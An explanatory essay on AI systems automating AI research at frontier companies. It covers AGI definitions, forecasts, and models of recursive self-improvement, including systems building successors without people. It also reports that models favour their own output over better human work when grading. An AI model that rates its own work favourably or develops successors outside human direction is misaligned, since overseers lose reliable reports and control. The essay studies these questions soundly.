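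*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

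Epoch studies AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks are only partly like those at OpenAI or Anthropic. But all three need people to plan experiments and interpret the results, so models that do this badly at Epoch probably do it badly at those companies too. Models may not fail at these tasks for long. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

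How companies train models helps explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that earn a reward, works best when a program can check each solution immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy to build and companies have concentrated their efforts. Developers can't reward a choice of research direction this way, because finding out whether it was good may take months, and even then no one knows what the alternatives would have produced.

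The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change and that he was not surprised the models were weak on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Carrying out research and directing it

Anthropic concludes from its own evidence that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. One employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

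The distinction between carrying out a plan and setting the goal is useful, but some of the evidence doesn't fit it. Writing serving code is carrying out someone else's plan, and OpenAI's agents usually fail at it. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. How well AI systems do seems to depend about as much on whether a program can check the answer as on who set the goal.

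Decisions about research direction also vary in scale. A researcher decides what to try in the next ten minutes, a project leader decides which experiments to run this month, and a company decides which projects get the chips. The next-step test covers the smallest scale, where Claude can sometimes correct a researcher but is usually worse than one who is doing well. The supervision project covers the middle scale, where the agents did very well with the help of a fixed score. No comparable experiment has tested an AI system at allocating a frontier company's chips. Such an experiment would be expensive, and the company would learn the result only after training the models.

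The closest evidence on that scale comes from OpenAI's interviews with its researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. The same researchers complained about agents' poor research judgment and about "AI slop", and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These reports are compatible because agents can produce good ideas without being good at telling them from bad ones. If agents make fifty suggestions and a researcher picks out the two that matter, the agents have contributed ideas, but the researcher has still directed the work.

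People still direct the work, but Anthropic argues that this matters less than one might think. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Running many experiments can also partly replace judgment, because a team that can test all its ideas does not need to guess which one is best.

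The weakness of this argument is that no team has enough compute to test all its ideas on a frontier model. Anthropic says that, because of Claude, its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. If a company has a hundred proposals but only enough chips to test ten, choosing those ten better may be worth more than generating another hundred. Automating the rest of the work makes good judgment relatively scarcer, at least until AI systems acquire it.

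AI systems may still develop research taste. Anthropic suggests that it could turn out like explaining jokes, which AI systems could not do for a long time and then could. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether today's training methods are enough. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is weak evidence that they are, but long-term choices are hard to reward in training, which is a reason for doubt.

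### How far up the ladder

AI systems clearly work as tools and as assistants that complete set tasks, which are the two lowest rungs of the ladder. METR's results support this independently of the companies, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

AI systems can also run whole experiments, the third rung, if the goal and scoring method are fixed in advance. The most impressive example is the supervision project, but Anthropic was reporting on its own work. METR's optimisation tasks make that report more believable, though they do not test a complete research project. Without a fixed scoring method, agents make errors like the misread token budget often enough that a person has to check their work.

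On the fourth rung, choosing what to work on, AI systems suggest ideas and make some choices within projects that people have set up. The tests by METR and Epoch AI are both evidence against their doing more than this. There is no evidence that any system has reached the top rung, which is producing a successor without people.

Anthropic's own index shows a similar pattern across the company. Claude led 26% of the AI R&D work there in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch's scale, an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. It had already written 80% of the code by May, so an AI system can write most of the code without leading most of the work.

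According to 凤凰网, Anthropic arrived at the 26% by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages from July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude rated how much of the work AI did. The Rundown AI adds that the index weights tasks by the human working time they take. The index measures how much of the work AI does, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate. A company whose researchers delegated very little could therefore have a high success rate and a very low index.

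Claude helped grade the engineering sessions, the next-step comparison and the index. Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about all such grading. Anthropic checked for this bias only in the next-step comparison. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe Claude is good at research, but it published results that make Claude look worse, including the 20% and the failure to transfer cleanly.

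METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has said that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its internal risk staff, and have them monitor key measures such as the index.

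## Does the ability to build AI show general intelligence?

Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, and building AI is one of the harder desk jobs that people do. Whether this puts Claude close to AGI depends on what AGI means, and most people who have tried to define it carefully did not make AI research part of the definition.

### Three definitions of AGI

In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". AI research is economically valuable, but it is a tiny part of all paid work. A system that could replace every AI researcher but do nothing else would fall far short of this definition. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but didn't define the term again.

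*Levels of AGI*, a position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes rating AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult who has the skill in question. An "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Competent AGI must reach the median on most cognitive tasks, and its range must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

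Morris and colleagues mention recursive self-improvement as one of the dangers some people associate with AGI, but not as a criterion for it. Their scale also includes systems that excel at only one task. They classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, as superhuman and narrow.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, hearing and long-term memory, and each counts for 10% of the total. The list comes from a theory of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of ability tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%.

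None of the ten parts is programming, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge. They list AI that builds AI as a separate type, "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI R&D by itself and produce markedly better systems. They say it might arrive before or after AGI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, again starts from a list of human cognitive abilities that AGI should match. A few less prominent proposals do include self-improvement. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) calls a system "self-improving" if it keeps gaining ability in at least one domain for seven days and meets some other conditions, but this is two levels below "full AGI". *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) makes sustained self-improvement part of AGI itself, but the improvement has to appear across many kinds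 of test, so a system that got steadily better at AI research alone would not qualify.

### Most people cannot build AI

A typical well-educated adult could not train a language model, but nobody thinks they lack general intelligence. If ordinary people are the standard, the ability to build AI cannot be necessary for AGI. A system that could learn a new office job, follow the plot of a film and notice that a colleague was upset might be generally intelligent even if it had never written code.

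People's ability to learn only weakly supports requiring a general intelligence to be able to build AI. Someone who knows nothing about AI today might be a good researcher after five years of study, and some definitions of general intelligence, including one that Morris and colleagues review, make the ability to learn central. But most people would not become good AI researchers in that time, so a system that learned as well as they do need not become one either.

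The answer changes if AI is compared with professionals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey report from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI by its performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. AI research is such an occupation, so AGI must be good at it under this definition.

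But the definition exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and the exempt tasks could be the ones that matter most. If deciding what to build next is one of them, a system could be AGI by this very demanding definition and still be unable to carry on AI development without people to direct its research.

### Could a system build AI and do little else?

AI research suits AI systems unusually well. The code, papers and results of past experiments are already on a computer. An agent can try something a thousand times overnight, and a program can often score the attempts. Physiotherapy has none of these advantages, because each patient is different, recovery takes weeks, and much of what a physiotherapist learns by touch never gets written down.

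A system could do well at AI research while lacking a basic ability, such as storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability. Models get around the gap by reading a lot of text at once, such as an entire codebase, or by searching records. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

AI research suits such workarounds because an agent that has forgotten yesterday's experiment can read the log. A new teacher has no log showing which of thirty pupils are lost and which are bored, and has to work it out. So a system could be very useful at an AI company and still be a poor teacher, even if teaching requires less specialised knowledge.

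Companies also have a strong incentive to train their models for AI research, because it is the companies' own work. The more they do this, the less we can infer about a model's other abilities from its success at AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten general systems could do AI research, but only one in ten narrow systems could. Finding the ability in a system would then multiply the odds that it was general by nine. If heavy training had spread the ability to six in ten narrow systems, finding it would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

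Morris and colleagues give a simple way to rule out general intelligence in a system, by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. By this test, no amount of success at AI research can make up for failing ordinary tasks. They leave open how many failures are too many, since people aren't good at everything either.

### The case for transfer

AI research consists of dozens of different tasks, which makes it quite different from chess. People once treated chess as a mark of intelligence too, until 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Owen and Bye say the range of tasks in AI research makes it unclear how close AI is to automating all of it.

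A system that built AI entirely on its own would have to plan months of work, make sense of ambiguous results, explain them to other agents and have original ideas. It would also have to judge what it produced. To make the next model give better legal advice, for example, it would have to tell good advice from bad, or at least know how to find out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that long contexts stop being an adequate substitute for memory when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, as a research programme does.

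All of these skills are useful outside AI. Anthropic expects that systems capable of automating AI R&D would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and that they could begin to revolutionise other fields. If this is right, a system that could build its successor alone would be much more general than a chess program, even if it scored poorly on hearing.

I find it hard to see how a system could do the whole job of building AI and still be narrow in the way AlphaFold is. The case for generality is much weaker if the system does only part of the job. An agent that makes training code run 52 times as fast has not had to plan over months or decide what was worth doing. Most of the evidence for generality would come from the tasks that are last and least convenient to automate, and people still do those.

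Two tests from autumn 2026 offer a limited check on whether research skills appear together in different fields. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments in AI R&D. Each model works on a fixed problem and decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs them, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own programming ability. Sherburn then compares how much compute the model and a human expert need to reach the same score.

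The best of the twenty models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. If an expert needed 23 hours on a chip to reach a given score, the model would need about 10. Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, which makes the result more impressive. But there were only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight.

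*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models also have trouble with open-ended choices in AI research, so their strengths and weaknesses look similar in the two fields, as we would expect if much of research skill is the same across fields.

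The models may have improved at both AI research and political science because of their general training on text from every subject, so getting better at AI research didn't necessarily make them better at political science. Ability in one can still indicate ability in the other, just as a cough can be a sign of a sore throat because one infection often causes both. But the cause matters for forecasting. If companies concentrate their training on AI research and the skills do not transfer, models will improve faster there than in other subjects, and AI research ability will stop being a good indicator of general ability just as people begin to rely on it.

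Political economy is also an easy case for transfer, since much of the work is analysing data on a computer. Neither test involved laboratory work or patients.

### A broader test

Freelance work is more varied. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

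In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. AI systems therefore became much better at both AI research and a wide range of other work in the same year, which supports the idea that these abilities rise together.

Opus 5.5 designs AI experiments better than Sherburn's experts, but it fails on about four in five freelance projects. This is fairly direct evidence that, in current AI systems, being good at AI research does not guarantee being good at a broad range of tasks.

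The comparison somewhat understates the model's ability, because the index gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. If every project had ten steps and any mistake ruined the project, an agent that got each step right 86% of the time would complete about 22% of the projects. At 92%, it would complete about 43%. So a model can fail most projects while being good at most of the steps, and a small improvement in reliability can double its score. The same arithmetic applies to AI research when nobody is there to catch the mistakes.

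The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, teamwork, and work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring. In each project, someone else has already worked out what the client needs and written it down, though working that out is often a large part of a professional's job. A score of 100% would therefore not establish that AI could do every remote job, let alone that it had general intelligence.

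A low score doesn't rule out AGI on every definition either. Most well-educated adults could not produce a professional architectural rendering or a working video game, so they would also do badly on the index. The index is a good measure of progress towards OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, but a poor measure of progress towards the standard Hendrycks and colleagues use. For their standard, it would be more useful to know whether Fable 5.2 can remember what someone taught it a month earlier.

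### Building something general

An AI system could produce a generally intelligent system without being generally intelligent itself, just as a factory can produce aircraft without being able to fly. Such a system is close to what Yudkowsky originally meant by a seed AI.

Suppose a system can do everything that AI researchers do but is very bad at teaching and at running a restaurant. Suppose also that the researchers would have needed ten years to build AGI, and that the system does the same work in one. The system is not AGI, but it would be a mistake to plan as if AGI were still ten years away.

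This inference needs two further assumptions. The first is that progress from today's systems to AGI is limited by research. If it is limited by computing power instead, a faster researcher will spend much of its time waiting. The second is that the system can get the experience its successor needs to learn from. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and it does not expect recursive self-improvement alone to immediately change how industry, markets or societies work.

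The drug example is a better argument against rapid change in medicine than against AGI. People become competent doctors with far less experience than watching every drug for decades, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more experience than they do. Today's models need far more examples than people to learn most things, so whether automated research leads to AGI depends largely on whether it finds a way for them to learn from fewer examples.

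Genewein and colleagues discuss recursive improvement mainly as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, new paradigms and large groups of agents. Their report starts from the point where AGI exists, so discussing it after AGI is not an argument that AGI has to come first. They think it plausible that a limited form has already begun, with AI systems making better training data for later ones.

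### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, makes separate predictions for a "superhuman AI researcher" and "top-expert-dominating AI". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) defines the first milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

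All the forecasters think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They therefore treat replacing AI researchers and general ability as separate milestones, but expect a short gap between them. If a forecaster gave the first milestone a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance, then AI that had replaced the researchers by that date would have a two-in-three chance of having also overtaken nearly every other expert.

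Such a short gap makes sense only if automated researchers can quickly build systems with much broader abilities than their own, or if a system that can replace the best researchers is already close to AGI. In either case, the automation of AI research would be a good early warning of AGI, though it might come only months ahead.

The forecast moved much earlier in less than three months, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. Before the change, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation. When they restrict the model to cases that match METR's estimate,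 its median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Several simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because most of the methods extend recent trends and would all give dates that are too early if those trends slowed.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, using the professional standard described earlier. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 2047.

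Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, several years later. The experts were also very uncertain about the timing. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065.

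Part of the gap of more than twenty years is due to timing. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn. One of its short-term forecasts already looked too slow before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI system would complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

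A new poll would probably give earlier dates, but perhaps not decades earlier. The institute asked experts about AI's likely impact on society by 2040, and when it repeated the question nine months later, their average answer had risen by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

Most of the gap must come from disagreement about the speed of progress, because the differences in definition partly offset each other. The panel's version of AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one, and waiting for most of the panel to agree could add some years. But top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best people in a field, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

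The disagreement could still be about when AI will replace AI researchers, or about how long AGI will take after that. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 may think that AI will not replace AI researchers until the late 2040s. Another with the same forecast may think that this will happen soon, but that it will then take twenty years to get from a superb AI researcher to a system that is good at every office job. Only the second view implies that the ability to build AI is a poor guide to general intelligence, and we can't tell from the date alone which view a panellist holds.

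The year before, METR (2025) had run a pilot survey with the same institute, putting hypothetical scenarios to eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It explored a related disagreement about whether automated AI R&D would transform the economy, which is closer to the right question for a future panel. Asking people to assume that AI has replaced the researchers, and then to estimate how long everything else will take, would separate their views on AI research from their views on how far AI's skills carry over.

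## When does AI-assisted development become recursive self-improvement?

Forecasters who expect automated AI research to lead quickly to AGI assume that AI will keep improving AI. They usually cite recursive self-improvement as the reason, but that term has at least three meanings.

### Three definitions

In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means some kind of feedback from what AI systems can do to how AI improves. People disagree about how strong the feedback has to be.

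Some people count any feedback from AI into AI development as recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham put Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in this group. This definition can't mark a new threshold, because AI has helped build AI for years.

Others call AI-assisted development recursive self-improvement only if each gain contributes so much to further gains that progress accelerates. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. AI that became ten times as efficient every year would be growing only exponentially, so to qualify, its yearly gain would have to rise, for example from tenfold one year to twentyfold the next.

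Under the strictest definition, which Anthropic uses, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, calls this the "maximalist" version. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrasts it with Clark's "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

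Acceleration and autonomy can each occur without the other. A system might design its successors without help but take longer on each one than on the last. Progress could also accelerate even if no AI system could continue it alone. For example, people might choose every project and approve every training run, while each model makes them productive enough to build the next one in half the time.

AI can also improve a lot beyond the point where a system can first build a successor alone. Cotra says a sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. AI development might still be far from both when a system can just about build its successor unaided.

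### What is the "self"?

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy" from "hard" versions. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard version, a system rewrites itself, perhaps replacing part of its own neural network with a more efficient design, and keeps its memories and goals. Only the hard version is obviously self-improvement, because when Claude helps to train a new Claude, the old model doesn't change.

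The writer Eryk Salvaggio asked in November 2026 what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that AI agents are usually copies of one trained model, so they lack the diversity that a self-improving system needs. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with each pass amplifying the last until only noise is left.

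His evidence is a test from summer 2026 that used research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents designed and ran their own studies of the same questions, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

The system that improves itself may be a whole laboratory. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of an "AI–R&D system", which includes the models, chips, tests and often the human researchers. Under that definition, if an employee notices that fifty agents are repeating themselves and gives them a better problem, the new direction has come from inside the system.

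This reply works for the definition based on acceleration but not for the one based on autonomy. If a company needs people to stop its agents from repeating the same steps without progress, the company may be improving itself recursively, but no AI system is. Under this reply, the term also covers chip companies, which have long used computers to design better computers. The strength of the feedback could be what is new about an AI laboratory, so the useful question is how to measure it.

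### Why the share of automated work is a poor test

AI companies have begun to publish the share of their work that AI does, and it is tempting to treat 90% or 95% as the point where self-improvement takes off. A rule from computer engineering shows why this is misleading. In 1967 Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

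Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work on a new model. If it does that work 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does it 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the other 10% takes as long as before, so the project can be at most 10 times as fast.

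The last few percentage points therefore matter most. The maximum speedup is 20 times if AI takes over 95% of the work, and 100 times if it takes over 99%. If the 26% of AI R&D that Claude led at Anthropic in August had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a company can change the mix. For example, it might use cheap agents to analyse small experiments more carefully, and so need fewer large ones. AI also speeds up work that people still lead. The real speed-up can therefore be larger than the formula gives.

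Even a large speed-up is not necessarily recursive, because recursion depends on how one improvement affects the next. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a company would get much more done, but no improvement would make the next one larger. The share of work that is automated at a given moment is therefore not enough to determine whether development is recursive.

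### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists predict whether an outbreak will grow by estimating how many others each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if the average is above one and dies out if it is below one. Burtsev applies the same idea to improvements in AI, using a recursive reproduction number, R, for the size of the next improvement that each one produces.

Suppose R is 0.8 and a company makes a first gain of 10 units. That gain leads to another of 8, which leads to one of 6.4, and so on:

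10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

With R at 0.8, the feedback eventually multiplies the original gain by five, but the successive gains shrink toward zero. If R is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last (10, 12, 14.4, 17.3), and the tenth alone is about 52, more than the total of all the gains at 0.8.

Near the threshold, the two cases are much harder to tell apart. After three rounds, the total is 28.5 if R is 0.95 and 31.5 if R is 1.05. But if R stays the same, the first total will never pass 200, while the second will grow without limit.

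Burtsev's own model is more detailed, because improvements take time to have an effect and research gets harder. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | AI's research capability |
| r | Baseline research productivity, which depends on things like staff, money and chips |
| f(x) | How much a given effort still achieves once capability has reached x |
| σ | How quickly research gets harder, meaning the rate at which f falls as x rises |
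| a | Recursive gain, or how much an increase in x would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way |
| χ | Operational closure, the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives the development process |
| g | The gain that research actually receives, equal to χ × a |
| τ | The delay before an improvement helps later research |
| Φ | The total feedback so far, which rises by g for each unit of x |

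To measure x, Burtsev takes a fixed set of tasks and calculates how much cheaper they have become, at the same quality and the same prices. The scale is logarithmic, so if every task came to cost half as much, x would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. The speed of progress at time t is then

dx/dt = r(t) × f(x(t)) × e^Φ

where Φ depends on the capability that existed at time t − τ. Better AI speeds up research through Φ, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, which slows research down through f.

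To find the threshold, imagine that a company gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. Let v be its normal speed of progress. The company now faces harder problems sooner than it would have, which shrinks its lead at the rate vσ. Its better AI also helps with research, which adds to the lead at the rate vg after the delay:

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vg × ξ(t − τ)

A lead that shrinks at the rate vσ lasts for an average of 1/(vσ). While it lasts, it generates new lead at the rate vg. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number:

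R = vg / (vσ) = g/σ = χa/σ

The company's speed, v, cancels out. This is the paper's most useful result because it means rapid progress is not evidence of recursive self-improvement. A company that doubles its staff and chips may progress much faster without getting closer to the threshold, unless the extra resources also change the feedback, for example by letting it test more of its agents' ideas.

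Operational closure can determine whether R crosses the threshold. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half of the potential gain reaches the next model, R is 0.75. If the company speeds up its reviews and tests so that 90% does, R rises to 1.35, which crosses the threshold with the same AI system and without removing any people. A fully autonomous group of agents would still have low closure if most of its findings were wrong or repetitive, which is where Salvaggio's objection fits into the model.

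The delay doesn't affect whether R is above one, but it limits how fast the gains can compound. However much research a company does, its lead can grow by a factor of at most R in each period of length τ. If R is 1.2 and a new model takes six months to start helping with research, a lead takes almost two years to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that time.

Research difficulty can end the process. Burtsev assumes that

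f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β

where X is the most that current methods can achieve and β sets how steeply research gets harder on the way there. This makes σ equal to β/(X − x), which grows without limit as x approaches X, so R must eventually fall below one. A discovery that opened up new methods would increase X and could push R above one again. Crossing the threshold is therefore not a point of no return.

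Burtsev simulated several scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. He set X to 1, AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and he set β to 2 so that research gets harder. He used a delay of six months and let closure rise from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grew. The baseline, taken from expert surveys, puts AGI in 2050 if AI gives no help. The peak values of R below follow from his formulas.

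| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The pattern is more informative than the dates, which are illustrations, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence are arbitrary. When a is 3, R rises just above one and falls back before AGI arrives, yet AGI still comes eleven years early. Nothing dramatic happens at the threshold, and a company with an R of 0.98 would develop in much the same way over a few years as a company with an R of 1.02.

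The improving unit could be larger than a single laboratory. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 units from every unit of improvement at the other, through published papers or staff who change jobs. If both improve by 10 units, each then gains 7 from its own progress and 4 from its rival's, or 11 in total. The pair is above the threshold, although neither company would be on its own.

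### Estimating the strength of the feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) try to work out which side of the threshold AI development is on. They largely avoid the disputed term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. People can still be involved, as long as the company doesn't need more and more of them.

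Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The main quantities are algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a company needs to reach a given capability), the capability of its models, and the rate at which it discovers further improvements. The feedback has two parts. Existing algorithms affect how easy it is to discover new ones, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if

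E1 + (E2 × E3) > 1

where E1 is the direct elasticity of discovery to efficiency, E2 is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and E3 is the elasticity of discovery to capability. If 1% more efficiency makes discoveries come more than 1% faster, the percentage growth rate itself rises. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, E1 is well below one and AI has added little, so steady progress has required ever more research.

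To apply this to AI, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than one:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
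- The response of research effort to capability is unknown, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

In other words, a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach it, research would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

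Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A lower figure would strengthen their conclusion. The estimated return to research is a bigger problem for it. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%.

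Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A recent rise can also be hard to see in an average since early 2025, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic came out after the economists' paper. We can't tell from the available numbers which side of the threshold the companies are on.

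Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow, because only the abilities that help with AI research belong in the condition.

The acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that procedure to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, which is another example of Amdahl's law. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples. The robot fills baskets quickly at first, but its early pace is a poor guide to how well it will pick the apples near the top.

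### Could better software be enough?

Most forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI can keep improving without waiting for new chip factories. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the main case for this assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider AI systems that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 such AI researchers. If they make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run 200,000, which doubles research effort. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the return to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the return is above one, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If it is below one, the extra researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems.

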